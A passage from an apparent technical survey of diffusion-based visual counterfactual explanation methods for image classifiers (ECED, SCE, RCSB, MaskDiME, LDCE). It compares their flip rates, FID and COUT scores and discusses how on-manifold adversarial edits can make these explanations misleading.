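Setting part of the gradient to zero is the pruning. It stops the attack from collecting many tiny changes across the background, so the search needs more updates and makes larger changes inside the region. Luu and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient v stays within 90° of the full gradient u, as long as some gradient remains in the region. The reason is that v is simply u with some entries removed, which gives

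cos θ = ‖v‖ / ‖u‖

If the region holds a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60°. A small enough step along v still lowers the loss, but more slowly than a step along u. The proof does not guarantee the search will reach the target class. In a test on 100 images, a threshold of 0.5 flipped every label, while 0.7, which leaves a smaller region, flipped 95%.

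On ImageNet, Luu and colleagues explained a ResNet-50 and compared their results with the published figures for ACE with L2:

| Pair | Flip rate, ACE | Flip rate, ECED | FID, ACE | FID, ECED | Split FID, ACE | Split FID, ECED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 81% | 98.5% | 67.7 | 63.1 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 95% | 100% | 74.1 | 47.0 | 102.5 | 76.6 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 97% | 100% | 107.3 | 44.3 | 160.4 | 71.2 |

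ECED's COUT was between 0.68 and 0.82 on all three pairs, far above ACE's. But for zebras and sorrels, the two methods had almost the same realism scores, and ECED's edits were less similar to the originals (SimSiam similarity of 0.86, against 0.90 for ACE).

On CelebA-HQ, ACE with L1 produced more realistic faces, while ECED changed fewer attributes and had a higher COUT:

| Measure | ACE, smile | ECED, smile | ACE, age | ECED, age |
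|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 3.21 | 7.56 | 5.31 | 12.4 |
| Split FID | 20.2 | 24.9 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| COUT | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Attributes changed | 1.56 | 1.32 | 1.53 | 0.84 |
| Correlation Difference | 2.61 | 5.08 | 5.40 | 4.93 |

Here ACE explained a DenseNet-121 and ECED explained a VGG-16, so a difference in COUT may reflect the classifiers as much as the methods. Luu and colleagues attribute the weaker realism to how they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for faces.

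ECED takes about 150 seconds per image, compared with 184 for ACE and 52 for DVCE. Like DVCE, it also gets information about the target class from outside the explained classifier. The prompt names the class, and Stable Diffusion can generate a zebra from the name alone, so some of the stripes could come from the prompt. Running ECED with the prompt but without the classifier's gradient would show how much the prompt contributes.

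## Adversarial changes that stay on the data manifold

ACE and ECED compute the classifier's gradient through a denoiser, which suppresses changes that leave the data manifold. This does not rule out every adversarial example. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but that adversarial examples also exist on it.

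### Attacks off and along the manifold

Checking whether an attacked image has left the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is, so Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset in which a program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them at random. For each attacked letter, they searched for the closest image that the program could draw of the same letter in the same typeface. This was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved the letter almost at right angles to the manifold. The result was similar for handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset, where they approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

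They then ran attacks along the manifold. An encoder turned each image into a short list of numbers, the attack changed each number by at most 0.3, and a decoder turned the list back into an image. Under their definition, the result is an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it even though the original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. To keep the true label fixed, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so the decoder for the digit 8 could draw only 8s.

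These attacks also succeeded, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were visible and meaningful. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are the same kind of errors that a classifier makes on new images. Their evidence is strongest for letters and simple shapes. On CelebA, most on-manifold examples did not look very realistic because the generative models could not reproduce faces well.

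### Realistic images from diffusion models

Diffusion models produce much better photographs, and researchers have used them to make realistic images that fool classifiers. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) imitates the photographs that classifiers get wrong without any attack. Such photographs often contain, or lack, something the classifier associates with a class. For example, a classifier that has linked sharks to the ocean may misclassify a shark lying on sand.

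NatADiff generates images that belong to one class but contain elements of another. These images fooled the attacked classifier about as often as images from the best existing attacks did, and they fooled other classifiers much more often. As measured by FID, they also resembled naturally misclassified photographs more closely than images made with adversarial classifier guidance alone did. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) reviews several methods of this kind and concludes that generative models are effective at producing natural adversarial images that transfer between classifiers.

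This transfer makes it harder to check a counterfactual with other classifiers. If they have all learned to associate sharks with the ocean, they may all assign the edited image to the target class when a person would not.

Collins and colleagues also suggest why guidance with an ordinary classifier so often produces invisible edits. The diffusion model pulls the image towards the data manifold, while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest region that it assigns to the target class. Adversarial regions often lie imperceptibly close to the manifold, so the image can reach the target class by moving into one of them while staying almost on the manifold.

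### What projection guarantees

There is still a good case for keeping the search on the manifold. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, worked out what happens when a program searches over the input z of a generative model instead of over pixels. To a first approximation, one gradient step changes the image by

Δx = λ · J · Jᵀ · ∇f

where λ is the step size, ∇f is the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the pixels, and J is the generator's Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel changes with each entry of z. An ordinary step in pixel space would be λ · ∇f, so the factor J · Jᵀ contains the generator's whole effect.

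In the earlier two-dimensional example of a mouth and a speckle pattern, suppose the generator turns (z₁, z₂) into (z₁, 0.01 · z₂), so its images contain only a trace of speckle. Then J · Jᵀ leaves the gradient's mouth component unchanged and multiplies its speckle component by 0.01², so the gradient (1, 10) becomes (1, 0.001).

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version for normalizing flows, which are generative models that can be run exactly in both directions. They call the results "diffeomorphic counterfactuals" because a diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. A well-trained flow puts nearly all of its images in the thin region where real images lie. As that region gets thinner, the factor for directions leading out of it approaches zero. A similar theorem for autoencoders and generative adversarial networks needs the stronger assumption that the generator can produce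 every real image.

*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) connects this result to diffusion models, which can be used to find the directions that run along the manifold. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) proves a related result for flow maps, which turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single step. Backpropagating a gradient through such a map removes the component perpendicular to the manifold. A variant of the method skips this calculation to save memory. FastDiME takes a similar shortcut, so its gradient is not projected in this way, and it has to rely on later denoising steps to remove off-manifold changes.

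To test their theory, Dombrowski and colleagues placed data on a helix in three-dimensional space, with one class on the upper half and the other on the lower half. They ran 1,000 searches directly over the coordinates and 1,000 through a flow, and all of them reached the target class. The median distance from the helix was 2.34 for the direct searches and 0.01 for the searches through the flow.

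On images, the flow produced changes with a clear meaning. It closed the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 to make a 9, and it enlarged the heart in chest X-rays when the target was cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Simple classifiers trained separately on the same tasks assigned the target class to these edited images much more often than to adversarial examples made in pixel space. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) adds support by showing that the part of a heatmap that runs along the manifold has visible structure, while the part at right angles to it does not.

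However, the theorems only concern where the edited image lies, not whether its new label is right, so they are consistent with the on-manifold adversarial examples that Stutz and colleagues found.

Results from Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that favouring small changes can produce adversarial edits even on the data manifold. They compared their method, which has no distance term, with a similar one that penalises distance from the original image. A larger penalty kept the edits closer to the original, but the separately trained classifiers assigned fewer of them to the target class.

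### Realistic edits that miss the target class

In practice, a generator may also fail to keep the search on the manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) points out that ordinary decoders distort the shape of the data, so a path through the generator's input space can produce unrealistic images along the way. Its method, RSGD, corrects each step for this distortion.

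Zaher and colleagues compared RSGD with other methods on photographs of animals, using the same type of generative adversarial network for every method. To check whether an edit had reached the target class, they found the 16 closest training images in that class and the 16 closest outside it. The semantic margin is the average distance to the outside group minus the average distance to the target group, so a positive value means the edit is closer to the target class. They measured these distances with a robust network that their own method does not use.

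| Method | Flip rate | FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a penalty on pixel distance (REVISE) | 98% | 18.5 | −0.48 |
| Search without a penalty, as in Dombrowski and colleagues | 92% | 23.5 | −0.14 |
| RSGD, using pixel distances | 96% | 12.9 | 0.03 |
| RSGD, using the explained classifier's features | 94% | 12.7 | 0.05 |
| Path through robust features (Zaher and colleagues) | 95% | 8.3 | 0.74 |

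RSGD produced more realistic images than the two simpler searches, but on average its images were hardly closer to the target class than to other classes. Zaher and colleagues describe many of these images as on-manifold adversarial examples. The search with a distance penalty had the highest flip rate and the lowest margin. Measuring in robust features favours Zaher and colleagues' own method, as the robust FID does.

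### A pocket along one realistic direction

An invented example shows how a realistic edit can be adversarial. Suppose t measures how far the corners of a mouth turn up, and every value of t gives a realistic face. The classifier labels a face "smiling" when the following score is positive:

s(t) = t + 0.6 · sin(15t)

The first term is the overall trend, which crosses zero at t = 0. The second is a ripple, unrelated to smiling, that the classifier learned in training. The face to be explained is at t = −1, with the corners of the mouth turned down.

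| t | Trend | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.39 | Not smiling |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.06 | Not smiling |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.29 | Smiling |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.70 | Not smiling |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Smiling |

As t rises from −1, the score first becomes positive near −0.37, then turns negative again near −0.24 and stays negative until 0. Between −0.37 and −0.24, the classifier labels faces "smiling" although their mouths still turn down. A search for the smallest edit stops at the start of this interval. Projecting the gradient onto the manifold makes no difference, because every value of t already gives a face on the manifold.

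A gradient search may not reach the pocket. The slope of the score is 1 + 9 · cos(15t), which is about −5.8 at the starting point. Small steps uphill therefore turn the mouth further down, and the search gets stuck on a local peak near t = −1.14, where the score is still only −0.55.

Smoothing the score solves this problem. Replacing each value with an average over its neighbours, weighted by a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, multiplies the ripple by e^(−4.5), or about 0.011, and leaves the trend unchanged. The slope of the smoothed score stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so a search from −1 moves steadily upwards, and the score becomes positive only at t = 0.

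### The smooth counterfactual explorer

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* introduced the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), which applies this idea to image classifiers. The paper argues that DiME, FastDiME and ACE have no mechanism against misleading local variations along the manifold.

Averaging a classifier over all the neighbours of an image would take too much computation. SCE instead distils the explained classifier, which means training a second network to reproduce its outputs. Several features of the training make this copy smoother:

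- An adversary alters the training images slightly, as in adversarial training.
- MixUp blends pairs of images and their target outputs in the same proportion, which encourages the copy to change gradually between them.
- Label smoothing moves the target outputs away from complete certainty.
- The copy's activation functions, which transform the signals between its layers, are smoother than the usual ones.

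The search then repeats these steps:

1. The program noises and denoises the current image and passes it to the smoothed copy.
2. It traces the gradient back through the copy and the denoiser, as ACE does with the original classifier, and changes the image.
3. A lock blocks changes that repeat an earlier counterfactual for the same photograph.
4. Inpainting restores the original pixels in parts of the image that do not need to change.
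5. The program checks the explained classifier itself and stops once its output has passed a chosen threshold.

ACE inpaints only after its search has finished, which can make a successful edit fail. SCE inpaints at every step, so it considers only edits that leave most of the image unchanged.

The lock makes the program look for a second explanation. For one smiling face, SCE changed the classifier's decision by adding heavy make-up over the smile, and also by adding a black outline around the face that left the smile untouched. A viewer can see both changes, but one face does not show whether the classifier generally responds to dark outlines.

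Smoothing gives the search a better direction, but a strict stopping threshold may still be necessary to keep it from stopping too early. In the one-dimensional example, a search that followed the smoothed score in small steps would still enter the pocket at −0.37, where the real classifier already outputs "smiling". The real score never rises above about 0.29 in the pocket, so a search that had to reach 0.5, a probability of about 62%, would pass through it and stop near t = 0.06.

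### Removing one mechanism at a time

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* reports an ablation on Square, a synthetic dataset of squares on plain backgrounds that vary only in the square's position and brightness and the background's brightness. The correct label depends on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness usually matches it in the training data. The classifier being explained, a ResNet-18, learned to rely on the background.

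The non-adversarial rate in the table is the share of successful edits that also flip the prediction of a second network distilled from the classifier. The background rate is how often the edits changed the background divided by how often the background outweighs the square in the classifier's decisions, so it can exceed 100%. Diversity is higher when two counterfactuals for the same image change different things.

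| Version | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Background rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 95.5% |
| No manifold projection | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 74.8% |
| No smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| No inpainting or L1 penalty | 100% | 93.6% | 25.8% | 6.5% |
| No lock | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 7.4% |

Smoothing does not replace manifold projection. When the search followed the smoothed copy without projection, more than half of the successful edits were still adversarial by this measure.

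Projection without smoothing did even worse. Only 2% of edits flipped the label, too few for the 50% non-adversarial rate to mean much. ACE, which also lacks smoothing, flipped 3.4% on the same dataset. The researchers attribute such failures to plateaus and local minima, like the peak at t = −1.14 in the example. Following the original classifier's gradient can therefore fail to flip the label even along the manifold, but these results don't measure how common adversarial pockets are.

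Removing inpainting and the L1 penalty barely affected the non-adversarial rate, but the edits then changed the background much less often. An edit can therefore count as non-adversarial without changing the feature the classifier relies on most. These results come from one artificial dataset with only four varying properties, and the relative importance of the mechanisms may differ for photographs.

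### What smoothing may hide

The main drawback of SCE is that a copy of the classifier determines which changes the program tries, although the final check ensures that the real classifier changes its decision.

Smoothing may also erase a quirk of the real classifier. In the example, the real classifier would label a genuine photograph at t = −0.3 "smiling", while a smoothed one would label it "not smiling". Someone who wants to know what the classifier generally treats as a smile can ignore the pocket, but someone looking for photographs that it will get wrong needs to find it.

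A real shortcut could disappear in the same way. If the classifier being explained uses a faint watermark, adversarial training may have made the copy insensitive to it, so the search would probably leave the watermark unchanged.

A smoother classifier also does not necessarily divide images into classes as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 adversarially robust classifiers on images designed to make other models disagree. On average, the classifiers' answers matched a participant's 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. An edit guided by a robust copy of the classifier may therefore still produce an image that people would not assign to the target class.

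## Restricting the edit to one region of the image

Manifold projection and smoothing affect how an edit looks, but they let it change any part of the picture. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* that such edits explain little. In their example, an earlier method edits a photograph of a jay so that the classifier labels it "bulbul", another kind of songbird. The edit changes the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Any of these changes, or several together, could have flipped the decision, and viewers may pick the one they expected.

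Region-restricted methods choose a region in advance and keep the rest of the photograph fixed. If changing only the bird's head is enough to get the label "bulbul", changes to the branch or the caption cannot have caused the new label. A separate edit can then test the feathers.

The edit shows only that changing the head is enough to change the prediction for this bird. The classifier may still use the rest of the image. Sobieski and colleagues point out that a new red eye might matter only in combination with features that were already in the photograph. A shortcut outside the region would also go unnoticed, because the edit leaves it unchanged.

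### Starting from a masked image

Let R be a mask that is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside. The task is to draw an edited image x′ from the distribution

p(x′ | f(x′) = y′ and (1 − R) ⊙ x′ = (1 − R) ⊙ x)

where f(x′) is the classifier's label for the edited image and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second condition makes x′ identical to the original x outside the region. This is a form of inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of a picture, with the extra requirement that the result must belong to the target class.

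An ordinary diffusion model adds noise to the whole image, so the classifier has little to work with in the early steps. Sobieski and colleagues instead use an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a related generative model that learns to turn one kind of image directly into another. Theirs turns images with a missing region into complete ones. The intermediate images are

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

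where x₀ is the complete image and x₁ is the same image with noise in the region. Outside the region x₀ and x₁ are equal, so the classifier always sees the surroundings clearly.

The method, called RCSB (region-constrained counterfactual Schrödinger bridge), works as follows:

1. The program blends the region with noise. It usually starts at t = 0.6, where the region is 40% original and 60% noise.
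2. The bridge predicts the clean image, which serves as the denoised estimate.
3. The explained classifier labels this estimate, and the program traces the gradient of the target class's log-probability back through the bridge to the current image.
4. The program smooths the gradient with Adam, a standard rule for training neural networks. Adam keeps running averages of each pixel's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second.
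5. It divides the result by the length of the first smoothed gradient, so the first push has length 1 and later ones stay on the same scale.
6. It adds the push to the current image and mixes the result with the clean prediction:

xₙ₋₁ = μ · x̂₀ + (1 − μ) · (xₙ + s · g)

Here g is the rescaled gradient, s is the guidance scale and μ is a weight that grows to 1 by the last step. The program repeats steps 2 to 6, usually 100 times.

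Because the weight μ grows, the classifier has the most influence early on and none on the final mixing step. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that weakening the classifier's influence towards the end may help to avoid adversarial changes. But the first push closely resembles the fast gradient sign method, an adversarial attack. At that point, Adam's averages of the gradient and the squared gradient contain only one gradient, so dividing the first average by the square root of the second leaves just the gradient's sign. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore gets a push of the same size.

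RCSB has no distance term. Only the mask and the late start keep the edit close to the original.

Sobieski and colleagues added the components one at a time and edited about 2,000 photographs of zebras and sorrels, with a region covering 30% of each image:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| Classifier's gradient on the noisy image | 46.4 |
| With the denoised estimate | 27.5 |
| With Adam smoothing as well | 23.1 |
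| With rescaling by the first gradient as well | 20.2 |
| With a late start as well | 16.1 |

The denoised estimate made the largest difference. The improvement from starting late is harder to interpret because FID here compares the edits with the original photographs, and a late start preserves more of each photograph.

### Choosing the region

ACE and FastDiME also confine edits with masks, but they derive the masks from the changes the edit makes. In RCSB, the region can come from any source, and Sobieski and colleagues tried three sources.

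The automatic option uses a heatmap from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The highest-scoring pixels are scattered, so the program divides the image into square cells, adds up the absolute scores in each cell, and keeps the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the image. With 16-pixel cells and a 5% share, the program selected the head in a photograph of a squirrel. Luu and colleagues also choose the region from a heatmap.

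The region can also come from a segmentation model that outlines whatever a text prompt names. With the prompt "lemon", for example, the program changed only the lemons in a photograph of several fruits. It made them more orange, and the classifier's answer became "orange". For the three pairs of ImageNet classes used in earlier tests, edits within these outlines had flip rates of about 99%, after the researchers discarded images where the outline covered more than 40% of the picture.

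Users can also paint a region with a brush. In one photograph of a cat, changing either the paws or the snout was enough to produce the label "tiger". In another photograph, changing only one of two cucumbers switched the classifier's label from "cucumber" to "zucchini".

### Results on ImageNet

Sobieski and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations for an ordinary ResNet-50 and compared RCSB with their own adaptation of DVCE. The RCSB results in the table use automatically chosen regions covering 10% of the image.

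| Pair | Flip rate, DVCE | Flip rate, RCSB | FID, DVCE | FID, RCSB | COUT, DVCE | COUT, RCSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 57.8% | 94.7% | 33.1 | 8.0 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 99.0% | 100% | 46.9 | 17.2 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 98.5% | 100% | 46.6 | 23.0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

They also adapted DiME and FastDiME to ImageNet. DiME flipped no labels at all, and FastDiME flipped between 14% and 20%.

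Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that the low FID is partly due to the unchanged pixels. With other settings unchanged, enlarging the region from 20% to 30% of the image raised the FID for zebras and sorrels from 9.5 to 13.0. The unedited 90% of each photograph also lowers split FID. On that measure, RCSB scored 16.2 for zebras and sorrels, and DVCE scored 43.9.

To test the bridge's contribution, the researchers replaced it with three inpainting methods based on ordinary diffusion models (RePaint, MCG and DDRM) and kept the guidance and the automatic regions. The flip rate was at least 96% for every method and pair of classes, but the images were much less realistic, with an FID between 42.5 and 63.8 for zebras and sorrels. The bridge therefore seems to matter for realism, while the guidance and the regions are enough to flip the label. Part of the gap in FID may come from the number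 of images, since each method had the same amount of compute and the slowest, RePaint, finished only about 400 images per pair. RePaint needs 2,410 calls to the diffusion model per image, while RCSB needs 100 calls to the bridge.

In a small user study, 13 of 15 participants with a background in machine learning found region-constrained edits more useful than DVCE's for understanding the classifier. Another 11 saw edits that corrected five misclassified photographs, and on average 80% of them said they could identify what the classifier had been missing. The study did not test whether they were right. The examples in the first comparison came from the paper's own figures.

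### Regions chosen at random

One of Sobieski and colleagues' experiments raises doubts about what these edits show. To simulate regions drawn by users, they paired photographs with random free-form masks, generated without regard to the image's content or the classifier. Edits confined to masks covering 10% to 20% of the image still flipped 88% to 97% of the classifier's decisions.

They also tried to steer the region away from important pixels. Before adding up the heatmap scores in each cell, they set the highest scores to zero. The last row of the table gives the result of doing this for the highest-scoring half of the pixels.

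| Region | Flip rate, zebra and sorrel | Flip rate, cheetah and cougar | Flip rate, cats | FID, zebra and sorrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring cells, 20% of image | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 9.5 |
| Random, 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 6.7 |
| Random, 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 7.8 |
| Highest-scoring cells, 10% of image | 94.7% | 100% | 100% | 8.0 |
| Top half of scores removed, 10% of image | 78.5% | 93.1% | 94.6% | 3.6 |

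Choosing the region carefully therefore made little difference to the flip rate. The most realistic edits, as measured by FID, were in the regions that should matter least to the classifier. COUT was not reliably higher for the better-chosen regions either. For zebras and sorrels, it was 0.85 with random masks covering 10% to 20% of the image and 0.72 with a mask covering the highest-scoring 20%.

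Sobieski and colleagues take these results as evidence that RCSB is versatile. In their examples of random masks, the edits mostly change the part of the animal inside the mask and leave grass and sky alone. A random mask will often cover some of the animal, and adding stripes to one flank may be enough to change the classifier's prediction to "zebra". If so, the classifier does use the features in the region.

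That explanation works less well for the last row, where Sobieski and colleagues infer from the falling FID that more of the edited pixels belong to the background. The classifier may rely on the background too, since zebras and horses tend to appear in different landscapes. But small adversarial changes within almost any region may also be enough to change the prediction. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a tenth of it has about 19,700. With the average weight of 0.01 from the earlier linear example, moving each of these values by 0.025 raises the score by 4.9, enough to lift a probability from 10% to about 94%. A change of 0.025 is about six levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

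The bridge should remove many faint patterns of this kind, but some may get through, as with ACE's denoiser.

Results for other classifiers are mixed. RCSB flipped only 36.2% of labels for an adversarially robust ResNet-50 on the zebra and sorrel task. A low rate would be expected if many of the ordinary ResNet-50's flips depended on its sensitivity to small patterns. Sobieski and colleagues think the likely reason is that the settings had not been tuned for this classifier. Two other robust networks had flip rates of 94.0% and 83.6%, so robustness alone does not explain the drop.

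A control experiment could test whether refilling a region is enough to flip the label. The bridge would fill randomly masked regions without the classifier's gradient. If the labels then stayed the same, the flips must come from the guidance. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains detectors of faked images, includes a similar control. Re-encoding each image without guidance from the detector gave a flip rate of 0%.

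Researchers could next use the segmentation model to create masks that exclude the animal. Flips would then have to come from changes to the background, either because the classifier relies on it or because the edit contains an adversarial pattern. To tell these apart, researchers could paste patches from real photographs of the target class into the same place. If the classifier relies on dry grass to recognise zebras, real dry grass should also raise its score for "zebra". An adversarial pattern should work only in the generated patch. Testing the edited image on a second classifier could also help, because an adversarial pattern fitted to one network often has less effect on another. None of the ImageNet measures in the RCSB experiments tests whether a second classifier also assigns the new label.

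### MaskDiME

RCSB fixes the region before the edit begins, but the pixels that matter may change as a mouth opens or a coat changes colour. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects the region again at every denoising step. It keeps DiME's losses and starting point but, like FastDiME, uses the one-step denoised estimate.

At each step, the program computes the gradient of the classification loss on the current clean image and averages its absolute value over the three colours. It then builds two masks, one inside the other:

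- The larger mask, M_z, covers the pixels with the strongest gradients (the top 5% for smiles and 10% for the other tasks). The guided denoising step applies only inside this mask. Everywhere else, the program inserts the original photograph with the right amount of noise.
- The smaller mask, M_x, covers the strongest half of those pixels, or the strongest quarter on CelebA-HQ. The program copies the new denoised estimate into the original photograph only inside this mask, and the classifier sees the result at the next step.

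In symbols, the two updates are

zₜ₋₁ = M_z ⊙ (guided step) + (1 − M_z) ⊙ (noised original)

xₜ₋₁ = M_x ⊙ x̂₀ + (1 − M_x) ⊙ x

The program also widens both masks slightly so that they form connected areas.

The second mask solves a problem Guo and colleagues noticed when they used one mask for both updates. As the clean image approached the target class, the classifier's gradient weakened and the losses that preserve the original dominated the update. With a smaller mask, the classifier receives an image that has changed less, so its gradient should stay strong for longer.

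MaskDiME is more than 30 times as fast as DiME and about 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME. It uses about a tenth as much memory as ACE or RCSB. The table compares it with RCSB.

| Task | Flip rate, RCSB | Flip rate, MaskDiME | FID, RCSB | FID, MaskDiME | COUT, RCSB | COUT, MaskDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, CelebA | 99.8% | 100% | 2.98 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Smile, CelebA-HQ | 98.9% | 99.4% | 3.04 | 2.51 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
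| Zebra and sorrel | 94.7% | 99.7% | 8.0 | 32.5 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 100% | 100% | 17.2 | 37.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 100% | 100% | 23.0 | 36.2 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

MaskDiME produces more realistic faces, but RCSB does better on ImageNet photographs. Guo and colleagues note that the classifier's gradients are noisy on datasets with many classes, which can put the mask in the wrong place.

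An ablation on CelebA smiles separates the effect of the masks from the effect of stronger guidance. The complete method uses a guidance scale of 8.

| Version | Flip rate | FID | COUT | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1, no mask | 55.2% | 95.8 | −0.16 | 6.15 |
| Scale 8, no mask | 100% | 15.9 | 0.96 | 5.71 |
| Fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 | 0.70 | 2.98 |
| Scale 8, same adaptive mask for both updates | 100% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 2.66 |
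| Complete MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 0.87 | 2.78 |

Strong guidance already flipped every label without a mask, so the masks did not raise the success rate. They did make the faces more realistic and roughly halved the number of attributes that changed. *Counter-DECEIVR* also reports a 100% flip rate without a mask, with edits spread across the whole image. The unmasked version has the best COUT in the table even though its faces had visible artefacts, so a high COUT does not guarantee a meaningful edit.

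MaskDiME also selects the region with the same gradient that guides the edit, so it edits the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive. For an ordinary classifier, these are also good pixels to attack. In the paper's face examples, the selected pixels cluster around the mouth, which suggests that the edits there are meaningful. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the random-mask experiment, which would show how much the choice of pixels matters.

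*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to latent diffusion's compressed images and makes it another 2.5 times as fast. At every step, it updates the region using a heatmap for the target class. If the classifier's push conflicts with the direction in which the generative model is moving the image, CLEAR weakens only the part of the push that opposes the model. At the end, it pastes the original pixels back outside the region to undo the effects of compression there. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, its split FID was 17.4, compared with 18.1 for MaskDiME and 20.0 for RCSB, and its flip rate was 99.6%.

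### Features that have no location

Restricting the edit to one region works best for features that occupy a small area. *MedDiME* (2026) used latent diffusion with gradient-based masks to edit rulers and pacemakers in medical images, leaving their surroundings mostly unchanged. Even for such features, *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) points out that copying the original pixels outside a mask does not guarantee that the mask covers the correct region.

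A mask is less suitable for a colour cast, which affects the whole image. Suppose a classifier of tissue slides relies on the average redness of the stain, and its decision changes when that average rises by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. An unrestricted edit can raise the redness of every pixel by 0.02, which looks like a slightly different stain, but an edit limited to a tenth of the image has to raise the redness there by an average of 0.2, which leaves a red patch with a visible border. A model trained to fill gaps so that they match their surroundings would tend not to produce such a patch. The search would then probably flip the label by changing some other feature, and the explanation would not show that the classifier relies on the stain.

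Overall blur, film grain and lighting cause the same difficulty. Choosing the region from a heatmap does not help, because these features are spread over the whole image rather than concentrated in a small area. Texture is an intermediate case. If the mask covers only part of a horse, adding stripes there may be enough to change the classifier's label to zebra, but the result is an animal with two kinds of coat, which a person would not call a zebra.

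Enlarging the mask solves the problem only up to a point. The bridge that Sobieski and colleagues used for ImageNet was trained on masks covering 20% to 30% of the image, and its results got worse when the mask covered more than about 40% to 45%. They also note that a region-constrained edit cannot show how changes in the interaction between objects affect the decision. A method that can edit the whole image is therefore better for testing for a suspected colour cast.

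## Counterfactuals from pretrained text-to-image models

Methods such as DiME and ACE need a diffusion model trained on the same kind of images as the classifier being explained. Training one takes days, and the classifier's training data may not be available. ECED instead uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model already trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so researchers can explain many classifiers without training a new diffusion model for each.

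Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, used a version of Stable Diffusion to explain classifiers of ImageNet photographs, faces, flowers, and breeds of cat and dog. They expect the method to do less well in specialised fields such as biomedicine. When they searched the space of compressed images with the classifier's gradient but without a diffusion model, the changes were imperceptible, so working on compressed images does not by itself prevent adversarial edits.

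The prompt alone can produce features of the target class, so a method has to make the edit depend on the classifier being explained. The three main designs, LDCE, DiG-IN and TIME, each do this differently.

### LDCE's consensus filter

LDCE, the method of Farid and colleagues, treats the diffusion model as a second classifier. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with a prompt such as "a photo of a zebra" (ε_c) and once without a prompt (ε_u). Predicted noise points away from probable images, so the difference ε_c − ε_u points away from the target class, as does the gradient of the explained classifier's loss. LDCE compares these two directions:

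1. The program compresses the photograph and adds noise, which gives the noisy compressed image zₜ.
2. The diffusion model makes its two noise predictions.
3. The program computes the denoised estimate from ε_u, decodes it into pixels and passes it to the explained classifier. It then traces the gradient g of the classification loss back to zₜ.
4. At each position i of the compressed image, it measures the angle αᵢ between gᵢ and (ε_c − ε_u)ᵢ. It keeps gᵢ if αᵢ ≤ γ and sets it to zero if αᵢ > γ.
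5. It adds the filtered gradient ĝ, and the gradient h of the L1 distance from the original, to the noise prediction:

ε̂ = ε_u + η · (λ_c · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖ + λ_d · h / ‖h‖) · ‖ε_c‖

6. It uses ε̂ to compute the next, less noisy image and repeats steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains.

The threshold γ was between 45° and 55°, depending on the dataset. If the classifier's gradient at one position is (1, 0) and the diffusion model's direction there is (1, 1), for example, the angle between them is 45° and the gradient is unchanged. If the diffusion model's direction is (0, 1) instead, the angle is 90° and the gradient becomes zero.

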